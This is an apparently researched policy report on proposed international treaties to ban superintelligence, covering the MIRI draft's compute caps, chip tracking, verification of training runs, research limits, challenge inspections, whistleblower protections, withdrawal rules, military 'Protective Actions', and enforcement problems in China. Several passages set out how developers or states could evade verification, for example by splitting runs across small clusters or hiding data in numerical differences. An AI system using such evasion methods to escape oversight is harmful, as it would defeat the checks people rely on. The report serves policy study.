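New chips are easier to track than old ones. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) estimated that only about three factories make the main processors for AI chips, though he called this speculative. China also has a growing chip industry. Under the draft, inspectors would follow chips from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

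Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent even between members, because a country could use the machines to build up its own supply of chips and then leave the agreement. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year, to prevent stockpiling.

### Telling training from other uses

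A data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete a banned run in a little over two days, so occasional visits would not be enough. The draft calls for continuous checks using inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic.

Inspectors would mainly need to distinguish training a model from running one. In a large training run, groups of chips process different pieces of data and exchange their results at every step. Chips that run a model for users exchange much less data. Slow cables between groups would therefore allow a chatbot to keep working but make training a new one very inefficient.

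Operators could also declare what their chips had done, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the work on other machines to see whether the results matched. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different equipment, and a dishonest operator could hide information in those differences. According to MIRI, Naci Cankaya found that inspectors who know the details of a developer's setup can reproduce a model's output exactly. Other researchers at MIRI developed a program that detects training from signs such as memory use and power consumption, without reading the data on the chip.

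These verification tools are new, and nobody has tried them against a government determined to cheat. MIRI also found that developers could spread a large training run across many small clusters, at considerable cost, so a limit on cluster size would need to be backed by chip tracking and whistleblowers. If the technical body could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This rule can work even with poor tools, but it could shut down ordinary AI services.

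The draft lets people run existing models freely because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. METR's estimate that AI has greatly accelerated Anthropic's research weakens that assumption and suggests that inspectors might also have to check whether a running model was doing forbidden research.

Preventing the use of a dangerous model that already exists would be a much larger job than preventing its training. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett, one of the draft's four authors, notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Deleting the model would not be enough, because the best open models take up only about a terabyte, and no country could prove that it had kept no copy. Scher and colleagues believed that their agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that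 advances in AI could make it less effective.

### Why restrict research as well?

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run after five years could achieve as much as a run 243 times larger could today. A legal run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4.

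Better training methods would also make small, unmonitored clusters more dangerous. With today's methods, 16 H100 chips running at half speed would need about 2,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training run. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about eight years using the methods available five years from now, or in about 12 days using those available in ten.

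To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five H100s after one year, less than one after three, and a fifth of one after four. A fifth of an H100 is within the range of a home computer, since an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, according to MIRI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

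Threefold a year may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by between 2 and 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but it had few data points and described its method as unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecast a reduction of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* found that most estimates for the first stage of training were several times a year.

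The choice of estimate makes a large difference to how long the limits would last:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Improvement after five years | Time until a run at the cap matches Grok 4 | Time until the 16-chip limit must fall below one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 times | 9 years | 4 years |
| 3 times | 243 times | 5.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 times | 100,000 times | 2.7 years | 14 months |
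| 20 times | 3.2 million times | 2.1 years | 11 months |

The larger five-year figures are extrapolated from rates that were measured over short periods and may not continue. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a compute limit could not stay fixed for the decades that a ban might need to last.

These rates come from a period when developers were also using far more compute each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement may have resulted from this growth. Most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 could have come from switching to the transformer design and finding a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes helped large models more than small ones.

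If that is right, capping compute would itself slow the improvement in methods, and the agreement might not need such strict research rules. But the same claim would also support another worry Scher and colleagues have, that progress can come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could make the limits obsolete before the technical body could react. They also fear that a completely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

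### Which research would be illegal?

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- **Training methods:** improvements that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- **Distributed training:** ways to build superintelligence outside monitored sites or evade the compute limits
- **Chip manufacturing:** better ways to make AI chips or their components
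- **Chip design:** faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would classify this research as either "controlled" or "banned". Scientists could continue controlled research if they let officials monitor and review it, but nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on applications such as medical diagnosis or climate models would remain unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

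Suppose a hospital researcher, while trying to improve a program that finds tumours, discovers a way to halve the cost of training any language model. The project is legal, but the discovery might not be, depending on whether halving the cost counts as reducing it "dramatically", which the draft does not define. Each country would set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries like this, and the technical body would decide how to classify them.

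The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even at a private company. American courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. A similar rule for AI would affect many more people, because universities and companies around the world already publish this kind of research.

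Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is usually a bad idea. They hope to keep the rules narrow, but narrow rules would be harder to enforce because researchers could present general improvements as work on a particular application.

### Checking what researchers do

Each member would need an agency that kept in touch with researchers in related fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in organisations that used to develop AI. A researcher's own government could have someone present at the interview.

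The institute thinks this is feasible because few people do the most important work. The contributors listed for six leading models add up to 2,708. Allowing for companies that publish no lists, the institute estimates that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions know the basics, so watching 5,000 people would miss a talented newcomer.

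Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in a run's code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. This check would catch only researchers who tried to use their discovery in a declared run.

In August 2025, Scher called the checks on research one of the plan's weak points. According to MIRI, Scher's 2026 follow-up paper examines more than 20 ways to improve these checks, including international search warrants and automated code reviews that alert a person only when they find something suspicious. Some gaps would remain. Barnett points out that a state might refuse to let foreigners inspect its classified projects, even if it had nothing to hide, and that researchers could move to countries outside the agreement.

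AI itself could create a bigger gap in monitoring, because interviews and employment records would reveal much less if a few people were supervising thousands of AI systems doing research. Barnett concludes that limits on human researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate their work. The agreement would therefore have to begin before such AI existed, or include much tighter checks on how models are run.

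### Inspections and whistleblowers

If a member suspected a secret data centre, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. This should stop someone from removing thousands of chips, though a day is plenty of time to delete files. Each country would accept at most 20 of these inspections a year.

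Every council member must approve an inspection, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory, which undermines the system where it matters most. The draft models its inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. A similar rule would be difficult with a council of two, but the draft could at least deny a vote to the country under suspicion.

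Without that change, the United States and China would depend mainly on their own spies and satellites to check on each other. The draft provides for this by barring members from interfering with surveillance by satellites and other remote sensors, and by requiring the technical body to give both governments everything it learns. Refusing an inspection would also be a warning sign, even if it did not show what was inside the building.

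Whistleblowers could provide evidence that satellites can't collect. The draft would protect employees, contractors, officials and their families from dismissal, prosecution and violence, and would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting a violation. They could report anonymously, and member countries would offer them asylum and help them travel safely. Scher and colleagues also considered proposing payments to whistleblowers, but noted that this could look like bribing citizens to betray their own country.

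Legal protection would do little for a scientist in a secret military laboratory whose government was breaking the agreement. The promise of asylum might help more, but the scientist would first have to get out. Still, a large secret project would need many people, and some of them might fear superintelligence enough to take the risk.

A country accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. A separate article would allow members to use force as a last resort. But because the council decides by consensus, it could not formally find the United States or China in violation unless that country agreed.

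### Changing or leaving the agreement

The technical body would test models trained within the limits. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP became much more capable than before, this would suggest that methods had improved despite the restrictions, and the body could propose lower limits. Larger changes would need an amendment, which would take effect as soon as every council member agreed. Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them. All members would attend a review conference every three years.

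This makes the agreement quick to tighten and hard for any one government to weaken. It also means that the United States and China could change every other member's obligations without that member's consent, and a country that objected could only leave.

The agreement has no end date, and a member could withdraw only if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The member would have to give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. During that year, it would have to give up or disable all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

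For the United States, that would mean losing its AI data centres before it left. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger, optional measures, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Countries could also put important data centres in a third country, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. Each measure would make leaving harder, but governments would have to trust a rival or a host country with computers that their economies depended on.

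### The September draft

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its website carried an earlier version of the agreement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The two texts have the same compute limits and the same 16-chip limit, and much of their wording is identical. They differ mainly in who makes the decisions:

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
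|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, who usually decide by majority | The United States and China, who must both agree |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Go ahead if a new global agency has not replied or asked for more time within 30 days | Need written approval from both countries' inspectors |
| Research limits | Any improvement in the capability or efficiency of leading AI methods, and all other approaches to AI | Only work that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines the checks |
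| Challenge inspections | Majority of the council | Both countries |
| Amendments | No member objects | Both countries |

The September version would be better at exposing cheating by a great power, since no country could block an inspection alone. Its amendment rule is much worse, because a single small state could block a change that everyone else thought urgent. Scientists would find the November version easier to accept because its limits on research are narrower, but it leaves more room for argument about what "materially" means.

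The chip limit was still changing shortly before publication. In the August talk, Scher described a limit of eight H100s, which would double the time needed to secretly exceed the training cap, to about eight years, but would also require governments to find many more small clusters. The notes to the draft in *If Anyone Builds It* say that 16 is probably still safe for some time, and both versions allow the limit to return to eight.

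## Which AI would stay legal under a ban?

Most people who propose a ban want to keep AI that finds medicines, drives cars or answers questions. They use three tests to separate it from the AI they fear. Aguirre judges a system by its properties, the MIRI draft exempts certain uses, and nearly all the proposals allow small models. These tests often give different results for the same system, and some would ban much more than superintelligence.

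### Tool AI

Aguirre wants companies to build "tool AI", which stays under human direction because it lacks high autonomy, high generality or high intelligence, or at least the combination of all three. He defines the properties roughly as follows:

- **Autonomy:** The system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, and so would any system that someone could easily modify to do this.
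- **Generality:** The system can do a wide range of tasks, including some that its developers did not train it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold does not.
- **Intelligence:** The system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system must do so across a broad range. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

Aguirre thinks people are so effective because they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that a machine with all three could replace them entirely. Some systems have only part of this combination, such as a bidding bot that acts alone but can only bid, or a small language model that can discuss almost any subject without being an expert in one.

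Tools can still be dangerous. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep the Future Human, Aguirre compares an AI tool to a chainsaw and an uncontrollable AI to a pet tiger. He would probably put an expert virology system in a higher risk tier even if it were narrow and took no actions itself. He would also restrict the public release of powerful models, since anyone who downloads one can usually remove its safeguards.

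The properties come in degrees, which would cause trouble for regulators. MuZero, a DeepMind program, counts as general on Aguirre's list although it only learns to play board and video games. A self-driving car that became as good as an expert driver would arguably have two of the properties instead of one. It would then need registration and independent audits, so making the car safer would put it under stricter rules.

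### Exemptions by use

Scher and colleagues look mainly at what the AI is for. Their draft would permit research on particular applications. It would also let the technical body exempt training runs for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the Director-General considers safe. An exemption could let a project train above the 10²⁴ FLOP cap under supervision, or make approval the default for smaller runs that normally need permission. The developer would still have to use methods from the approved list, and the United States or China could veto the exemption.

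A developer could abuse an exemption for medical technology by training a general model on medical journals, chemistry and ordinary text, then calling it medical. To catch this, inspectors could check the training data and test the model on tasks unrelated to medicine.

Honest applications would be harder for the technical body to judge. A program that finds tumours in scans doesn't need to write computer code or discuss law, but an assistant that reads patients' notes, follows a doctor's instructions and weighs conflicting studies needs many of the same abilities as a chatbot. If the body allowed the best possible medical assistant, it might also be allowing a new general model.

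### Exemptions by size

Exempting small models is the easiest rule to enforce, because inspectors do not have to decide what a model is for. But a model's size is a poor measure of some dangers. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold for models trained on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Some biology models predict how transmissible or drug-resistant a virus is, which could help someone choose a more dangerous virus.

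By contrast, the MIRI draft could let a medical model exceed the general limit. The two rules address different fears. A narrow biology model could help a terrorist but is unlikely to escape human control. A government worried about both risks would need a separate rule for each.

Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission allows exceptions for models above the threshold that lack generality and models below it that have it. AlphaFold and a driving system would probably fall outside this definition without a special exemption.

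Negotiators could borrow this test, but misclassification would be more serious under a ban. In Europe, a company that the Commission misclassifies has to write more documents, while under a ban the same mistake could make its model illegal. Companies would therefore contest many more cases.

### Four systems under three tests

The table applies Aguirre's properties, the MIRI draft's exemptions, and a plain cap of 10²⁴ FLOP with no exceptions.

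| System | By properties | By use | By size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Legal, perhaps with a safety case | Legal, and a large run could get an exemption | AlphaFold legal, but some larger protein models banned |
| Self-driving system | Legal, with more oversight if it drives at expert level | Legal, and a large run could get an exemption | Depends on the compute used |
| Chatbot already deployed | Legal, with an approved safety case if it is at expert level | Legal to run, but with a limit on further training | Banned if it is as large as GPT-4 |
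| General agent that writes software | Legal only with guarantees that nobody can yet give | Legal to run if it predates the agreement; a new one must stay under the cap | Legal if its model is under the cap |

A cap based only on training compute would restrict some protein models. The 2021 version of AlphaFold took only a few times 10²¹ FLOP, so nobody would have needed permission to train it. ESM3, a 2024 model that learns from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text, took slightly more than 10²⁴. According to Epoch AI, the largest models of this type use about ten times as much training compute as specialised ones like AlphaFold.

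Even ESM3's generality is debatable. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts it in the same "general-purpose" category as leading language models, although it works only on biology.

The tests differ most on the chatbot and the agent, which may be the same model. A programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent without changing the model's weights, by letting it run commands on a computer and feeding the results back to it. Under Aguirre's test, an expert-level chatbot would then move into the highest legal tier. Under the MIRI draft, its status would stay the same, because that depends on when and how the developer trained the model.

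The draft would therefore let people keep the strongest agents that existed when it took effect, but forbid a new, much weaker chatbot that exceeded the cap. The Casar–Sanders bill might ban both because its definition is broader.

### Does the science come from specialised or general models?

Exemptions for specialised AI protect science only if specialised AI does most of the scientific work, but general models now do a good deal of it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a large language model, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Some of those biologists may have used the model only to edit their writing, so the figure is not evidence that the two kinds of AI contributed equally to discoveries.

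Direct comparisons of general and specialised models have had mixed results. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions that require them to interpret evidence from real experiments, including images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, while the four specialised in science averaged 25.0%. All of them were language models that can also process images, so the test doesn't measure programs like AlphaFold.

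*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a large general model with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. On a task about protein fluorescence, the general model scored 78.14 and the biology model 2.57. On one about protein function, they scored 72.70 and 19.79. The general model's developers see this as evidence that general ability helps with specialised work. But their model was also much larger and its training text was more fluently written, so generality may not explain the whole difference.

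*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) found that small specialised models often beat much larger general ones in the studies it reviewed. A specialised model does not use capacity on small talk or dozens of languages, and its developers can check its answers against the established facts of one field.

Biologists also disagree about how much model size matters. *AI for Biologists* (2026) reports that larger protein models do not consistently predict the effects of mutations better, and suggests that new kinds of data may help more than scale. In Latent Space's *ESM*, an interview with Alex Rives, whose team built ESM3, the editors say that models get predictably better at capturing protein structure and function with more compute. Both claims could be true because they are about different tasks.

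Specialised models seem strongest where the question is well defined and data are plentiful, as in predicting a protein's shape. General models have the advantage in work that mixes reading, interpreting results and writing code. A ban that exempted only specialised AI would protect the first kind of work but stop development of the tools for the second. Some fields have no obvious specialised substitute for general models. In mathematics, for example, OpenAI has run thousands of agents at once on open problems, according to *Organizing Intelligence* (2026).

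### Building a general system from narrow parts

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is a major source of the idea that narrow AI could replace a single general agent. It describes a growing collection of AI services, such as translation and engineering design, that could together do almost any task. One of these services would develop new ones.

Aguirre similarly suggests combining narrow models with ordinary software so that people can follow what each part does. Only the combined system would be both highly general and highly capable, and people would keep control of it.

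Drexler's argument also shows how a ban aimed at single systems could fail by permitting every part of a superintelligence. The collection of services he describes would reach a superintelligent level without containing a general agent, and it would automate AI research along the way. He warned that such services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower bad actors.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes a "patchwork AGI" that could emerge without anyone planning it, when agents with different skills pass work to each other. To produce a financial report, one agent might collect the figures, another analyse them and a third write the text. Companies have already adopted common standards for connecting agents, so the agents could come from many developers, and a regulator might not know which developer to hold responsible.

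*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that superintelligence might arise from a network of AGI agents, such as a fully automated corporation. Aguirre's strictest rules would already cover those agents, so the bigger gap in a ban like his is a network of weaker agents.

AI agents still have difficulty coordinating. *Organizing Intelligence* reports a finding by OpenAI's researchers that agents trained together easily end up working separately instead of dividing up the job. This may slow the development of a patchwork AGI, but regulators should not rely on it, because companies have a strong commercial incentive to fix the problem.

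The MIRI draft counts each training run separately, so a company could train 200 specialised models with just under 10²² FLOP each and report none of them, although together they would have used about twice the cap. That total exaggerates the danger, because 200 small models are not equivalent to one large one. Still, only the draft's general ban on working towards superintelligence would cover the combination.

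Aguirre's method adds up the compute of every model used to produce an answer, but these 200 models together would reach only 0.2% of his limit. He would have to rely on the three properties instead, and regulators would have to reassess the whole system whenever someone connected a new part.

### Getting more capable after training

An AI system that is legal under a ban can also become more capable without new training. Aguirre points out that an AI must be about 97% reliable at each step to complete a 20-step task half the time. At 90% reliability per step, it would succeed only 12% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. Software that caught most of a chatbot's mistakes could therefore turn it from a tool that needs constant supervision into an agent that works mostly on its own.

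Developers can also let a model use more compute on each answer. Aguirre estimates that o3 used between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP on each question in a set of abstract puzzles. The MIRI draft would allow training runs without a report only up to 10²² FLOP, but it sets no limit on the compute used to answer a question. On a test of PhD-level science questions, o3 scored 88%, while the earlier GPT-4o scored 56% and human experts scored 70%. Some of the gain over GPT-4o came from further training, which the draft would limit.

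The draft is unclear about improvements that do not change a model's weights. It does not count better prompts as training, and its article on research restricts better methods "for training general-purpose AI systems". But the commentary by Scher and colleagues says the ban also needs to cover better methods for running models. If negotiators followed the commentary, a firm that made a chatbot more reliable at booking travel might be doing illegal research. If they followed the article, permitted models could keep improving.

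Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that changes the weights of someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. For DeepSeek-R1, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 13 times what the MIRI draft would allow. Neither rule would cover a change that added a dangerous ability using little compute.

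### How much would a ban give up?

Aguirre argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of superintelligence. People have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and some of the most capable systems are narrow. He would rather give better tools to biologists and chemists than replace them with "a million digital geniuses". The argument has some support in medicine, where a new drug has to go through years of human trials whichever AI designed it.

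In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe could be final. However, people who are seriously ill now may die before the cures arrive.

The disagreement depends on the size of the risk, how many deaths superintelligence would prevent, and whether future generations count, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, as many as occur in 13 years. If superintelligence would otherwise prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a ban that removed the risk would be worth a delay of up to 13 years, counting only people alive today. If it would prevent a quarter of deaths, the ban would be worth a delay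 of up to about 53 years. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% would accept a tenth of these delays, and someone who also counts future generations might accept far longer ones.

How much people would lose also depends on which ban governments adopt. Aguirre's plan sets high compute limits and allows general systems that answer expert questions but do not act on their own. His claim that people would lose little is plausible for that kind of ban, but much less plausible for the MIRI draft, which would stop developers from training better general models. The evidence that general models help with science is mainly an argument against the MIRI draft.

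A freeze that began later would give up less, because people could keep stronger models, but those models would also need closer monitoring.

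## How could the United States, China and other states be brought in?

A ban would not last long without the United States and China, whose companies develop most of the leading AI. The proposals differ on who should move first. One country could stop alone and invite others to follow, the United States and China could make a deal that others join, or all countries could sign a treaty together.

### Who should go first?

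PauseAI thinks individual countries should pause now, especially the United States, or even just California, because almost all the leading AI companies are there. But the group accepts that no country will risk its competitive advantage for long while others continue. It therefore wants an international summit to follow and lead to its proposed treaty for all UN members.

Aguirre would also begin with an American pause and use the threat of ending it to get other governments to negotiate. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home, adopt a policy of preventing it everywhere, and negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement with other countries.

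An American ban would not need any other government's consent, and the US government can act quickly when it wants to. Miotti describes how the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which forced the company to disable both that model and the more powerful Mythos. That order covered existing models, though, and stopping companies from training new ones would probably take a new law.

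Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused first, the nearest Chinese company would reach the American level in about six months. They say it is unclear how much longer China would need to build superintelligence. A president could therefore offer a short pause to get talks started, but pressure to end it would grow with every month that China did not respond.

Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China together, because they think the two countries have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else and that a small council can change the rules faster than a large one. Other governments may resent this arrangement. MIRI writes that the council would consist of the two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately", so a country that joined later might never get a vote.

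A treaty open to everyone would be fairer and would leave fewer places to run a forbidden project. China's government favours this approach in principle. In September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, but that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. But if a treaty needs all 193 UN members to sign, any one of them can hold it up.

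A deal between the United States and China looks like the best place to start, because it would remove each country's main reason to keep racing. But Scher and colleagues expect that without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up in a couple of years, so the two governments would have to start recruiting others almost immediately.

### From a joint declaration to binding limits

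Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their whole agreement in one step. Appendix C of their paper describes six stages that could lead to it and beyond, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. **Joint commitments:** The American and Chinese leaders promise not to use AI for certain purposes. They also promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. Both countries start tracking chips and researching ways to verify a later agreement.
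2. **Secure channels and disclosure:** Senior AI and cybersecurity officials get a secure way to contact each other. Every year, each government tells the other in confidence what its most important AI systems can do, what hardware they use and where its data centres are. It keeps the models' weights and algorithms secret. Each also gives notice before large training runs and releases.
3. **Tested verification:** The two countries negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and try out ways to check how chips are being used. Other countries make their own safety commitments and invest in shared research facilities.
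4. **Binding limits:** The agreement takes effect.
5. **Preparation:** Researchers work on alignment, while governments prepare for problems such as unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. **Superintelligence:** The world uses those solutions to build it safely.

The first stage would extend a 2024 understanding between the United States and China that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. Each later stage would require slightly more trust than the last and give each government a chance to catch the other lying while the stakes are still fairly low. In stage two, for example, American satellites could check whether China had left a large data centre off its list, before either country had given up anything important.

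The weakness of this approach is that companies could keep training larger models until stage four. The appendix sets no deadlines and names no event that would move the countries from one stage to the next. Suppose the first three stages took two years each, and the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year. After those six years, a training run at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much as a run of about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP today (3⁶, or 729, times larger), which is more than Grok 4 took. The negotiators would have to set a much lower cap and track much smaller groups of chips than the draft proposes.

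MIRI thinks a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could make governments move faster. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues want governments to find out where the world's AI chips are and to avoid building secret data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

### What would persuade other countries to join?

Scher and colleagues expect most governments to sign once they understand the danger. They suggest offering hesitant governments security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions if that fails.

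Access to chips is probably the best of these offers. Anyone can download a good open model, but a country needs many chips to run it for millions of people. Under the plan in Keep the Future Human, members could keep buying advanced chips and would receive technical help managing their AI systems, while outsiders would face export controls. This is a good deal for a country that wants AI in its schools and hospitals and has no chip industry, but a poor one for a country that hopes to train a leading model, because joining would mean giving up that ambition.

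Members could also share the benefits of AI. The second stage in Appendix C includes pooled resources, so countries could use advances in AI without paying for a full programme of their own. This offer would be worth more under *A Narrow Path*, whose international laboratory would keep producing new discoveries, than under the MIRI draft, which would stop anyone from training better general models.

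Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. If China joined a ban, it could bring many of these partners with it. If the United States tried to build a coalition without China, partners that disliked its terms could turn to China for the chips and models that Washington withheld.

Miotti would use export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services to deal with holdouts. Article I of the MIRI draft requires members only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against outsiders, so a small country could join without having to confront a powerful neighbour.

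Sanctions may not stop a determined government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite being sanctioned. Cutting off chips should work better than general economic pressure, because a government can put up with poverty but cannot train a large model without chips. That advantage will shrink if more countries learn to make their own.

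### When could members use force?

If these measures failed, Article XII of the MIRI draft would let members take "Protective Actions" by sabotaging, seizing or destroying AI facilities.

A member could hack a project, seize its chips or bomb the building that housed them if it had credible evidence that the project was trying to build superintelligence or was about to. It would not need the Executive Council's permission. The project could belong to a government, a company or any other group, inside or outside the agreement. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

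The article has several safeguards:

- **Purpose:** The action must be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at stopping superintelligence. Members may not use it to take territory or resources, or to overthrow a government.
- **Civilians:** The attacker must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- **Public statement:** As soon as security permits, the attacker must explain what it is targeting, why, and what would make it stop.
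- **End:** The attacker must stop once the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, or the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chips. It must also stop if it decides for itself that the threat is over.
- **Review:** The council examines every action afterwards. If it finds one unjustified, it can call for sanctions against the attacker.

Members would also promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions. A state that left the agreement could still become a target if it started work on superintelligence.

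Many arms-control treaties leave the threat of force implicit. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they think a clear threat deters better and written rules make abuse less likely. MIRI adds that a government afraid enough of superintelligence might attack with or without a treaty, and that inspections and a way to settle disputes would give it alternatives. MIRI's point is the best argument for Article XII, though it would also support a treaty with the same inspections and no clause on force.

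The draft refers to the "escalatory nature" of these actions, and the danger is greatest between the two founding members. If China concluded that an American company was secretly training a superintelligence in Texas, Article XII would allow it to bomb the data centre, and the United States would have promised not to strike back. It is hard to imagine an American president keeping that promise. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack and the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

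The review would not help much in such a case, because either country could block a finding against itself. And a country outside the agreement would never have promised not to retaliate.

The legal basis is also weak. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and governments have long disagreed about when a country may strike first.

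Governments could also use the exception for emergencies to get around the rule about trying other measures first. Suppose a country outside the agreement gathered 20,000 smuggled H100s. At half their peak speed, the chips would pass the draft's cap on training in about 28 hours, far too soon for sanctions to work. A nervous government could call that an emergency. But the same chips would need about 19 months to repeat Grok 4's training run, so there would probably be time for diplomacy unless training methods had improved greatly.

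A country accused of cheating would have to explain itself within five days, because Scher and colleagues hope that quick rulings would persuade governments to wait before attacking. The article would still work best as a threat against small countries and private groups, and would do least to settle a dispute between the United States and China, on whom the whole agreement depends.

### Could China enforce a ban at home?

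A treaty could also fail after China signed it. A critic who studied ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, in light of Chinese politics argues that it needs national agencies independent enough to shut down training runs, prosecute people and dissolve companies, and that China has no such agencies. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and face pressure from local governments and favoured businesses. The critic expects them to follow the treaty at first, then make small concessions that together let a company get close to superintelligence.

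In China, local officials would handle much of the daily enforcement, and they earn promotion through growth, investment and prestige. A successful AI company brings all three, so they might shield it from inspectors. During the campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and delayed enforcement to protect local industry until Beijing sent in its own inspection teams.

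The critic also worries that companies would find gaps in the compute rules, and that their internal oversight committees would be too weak to object. Western companies might look for the same gaps, but the critic thinks the problem would be worse in China because competition is fiercer there and companies face less legal liability.

The last problem is that a national government's reason to honour a treaty could weaken over time. China has a strong reason while it needs foreign chips and the treaty gives it access to them, but it would lose less by leaving once it can make enough good chips itself. The critic says the same of the United States, which is already less dependent on other countries.

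American chip restrictions may be speeding up China's move towards making its own chips. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators broadly agree that further restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The United States cannot easily offer chips as a reward for joining a treaty while also withholding them to stay ahead in AI. It could offer to lift its restrictions in exchange for a ban, but that offer will lose value as China's own chips improve.

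The critic suggests several repairs:

- **Competence instead of independence:** China's nuclear safety agencies sit within ministries led by the Party, yet they work with international inspectors and have a good record. An AI treaty could require the same competence and openness to inspection.
- **Help that doubles as oversight:** An international agency could give local officials equipment and training, which would also let it see what they were doing without accusing them of anything.
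- **Central control:** Beijing could send its own inspectors, as it did for air pollution, and use the Party committees that already exist inside technology companies.
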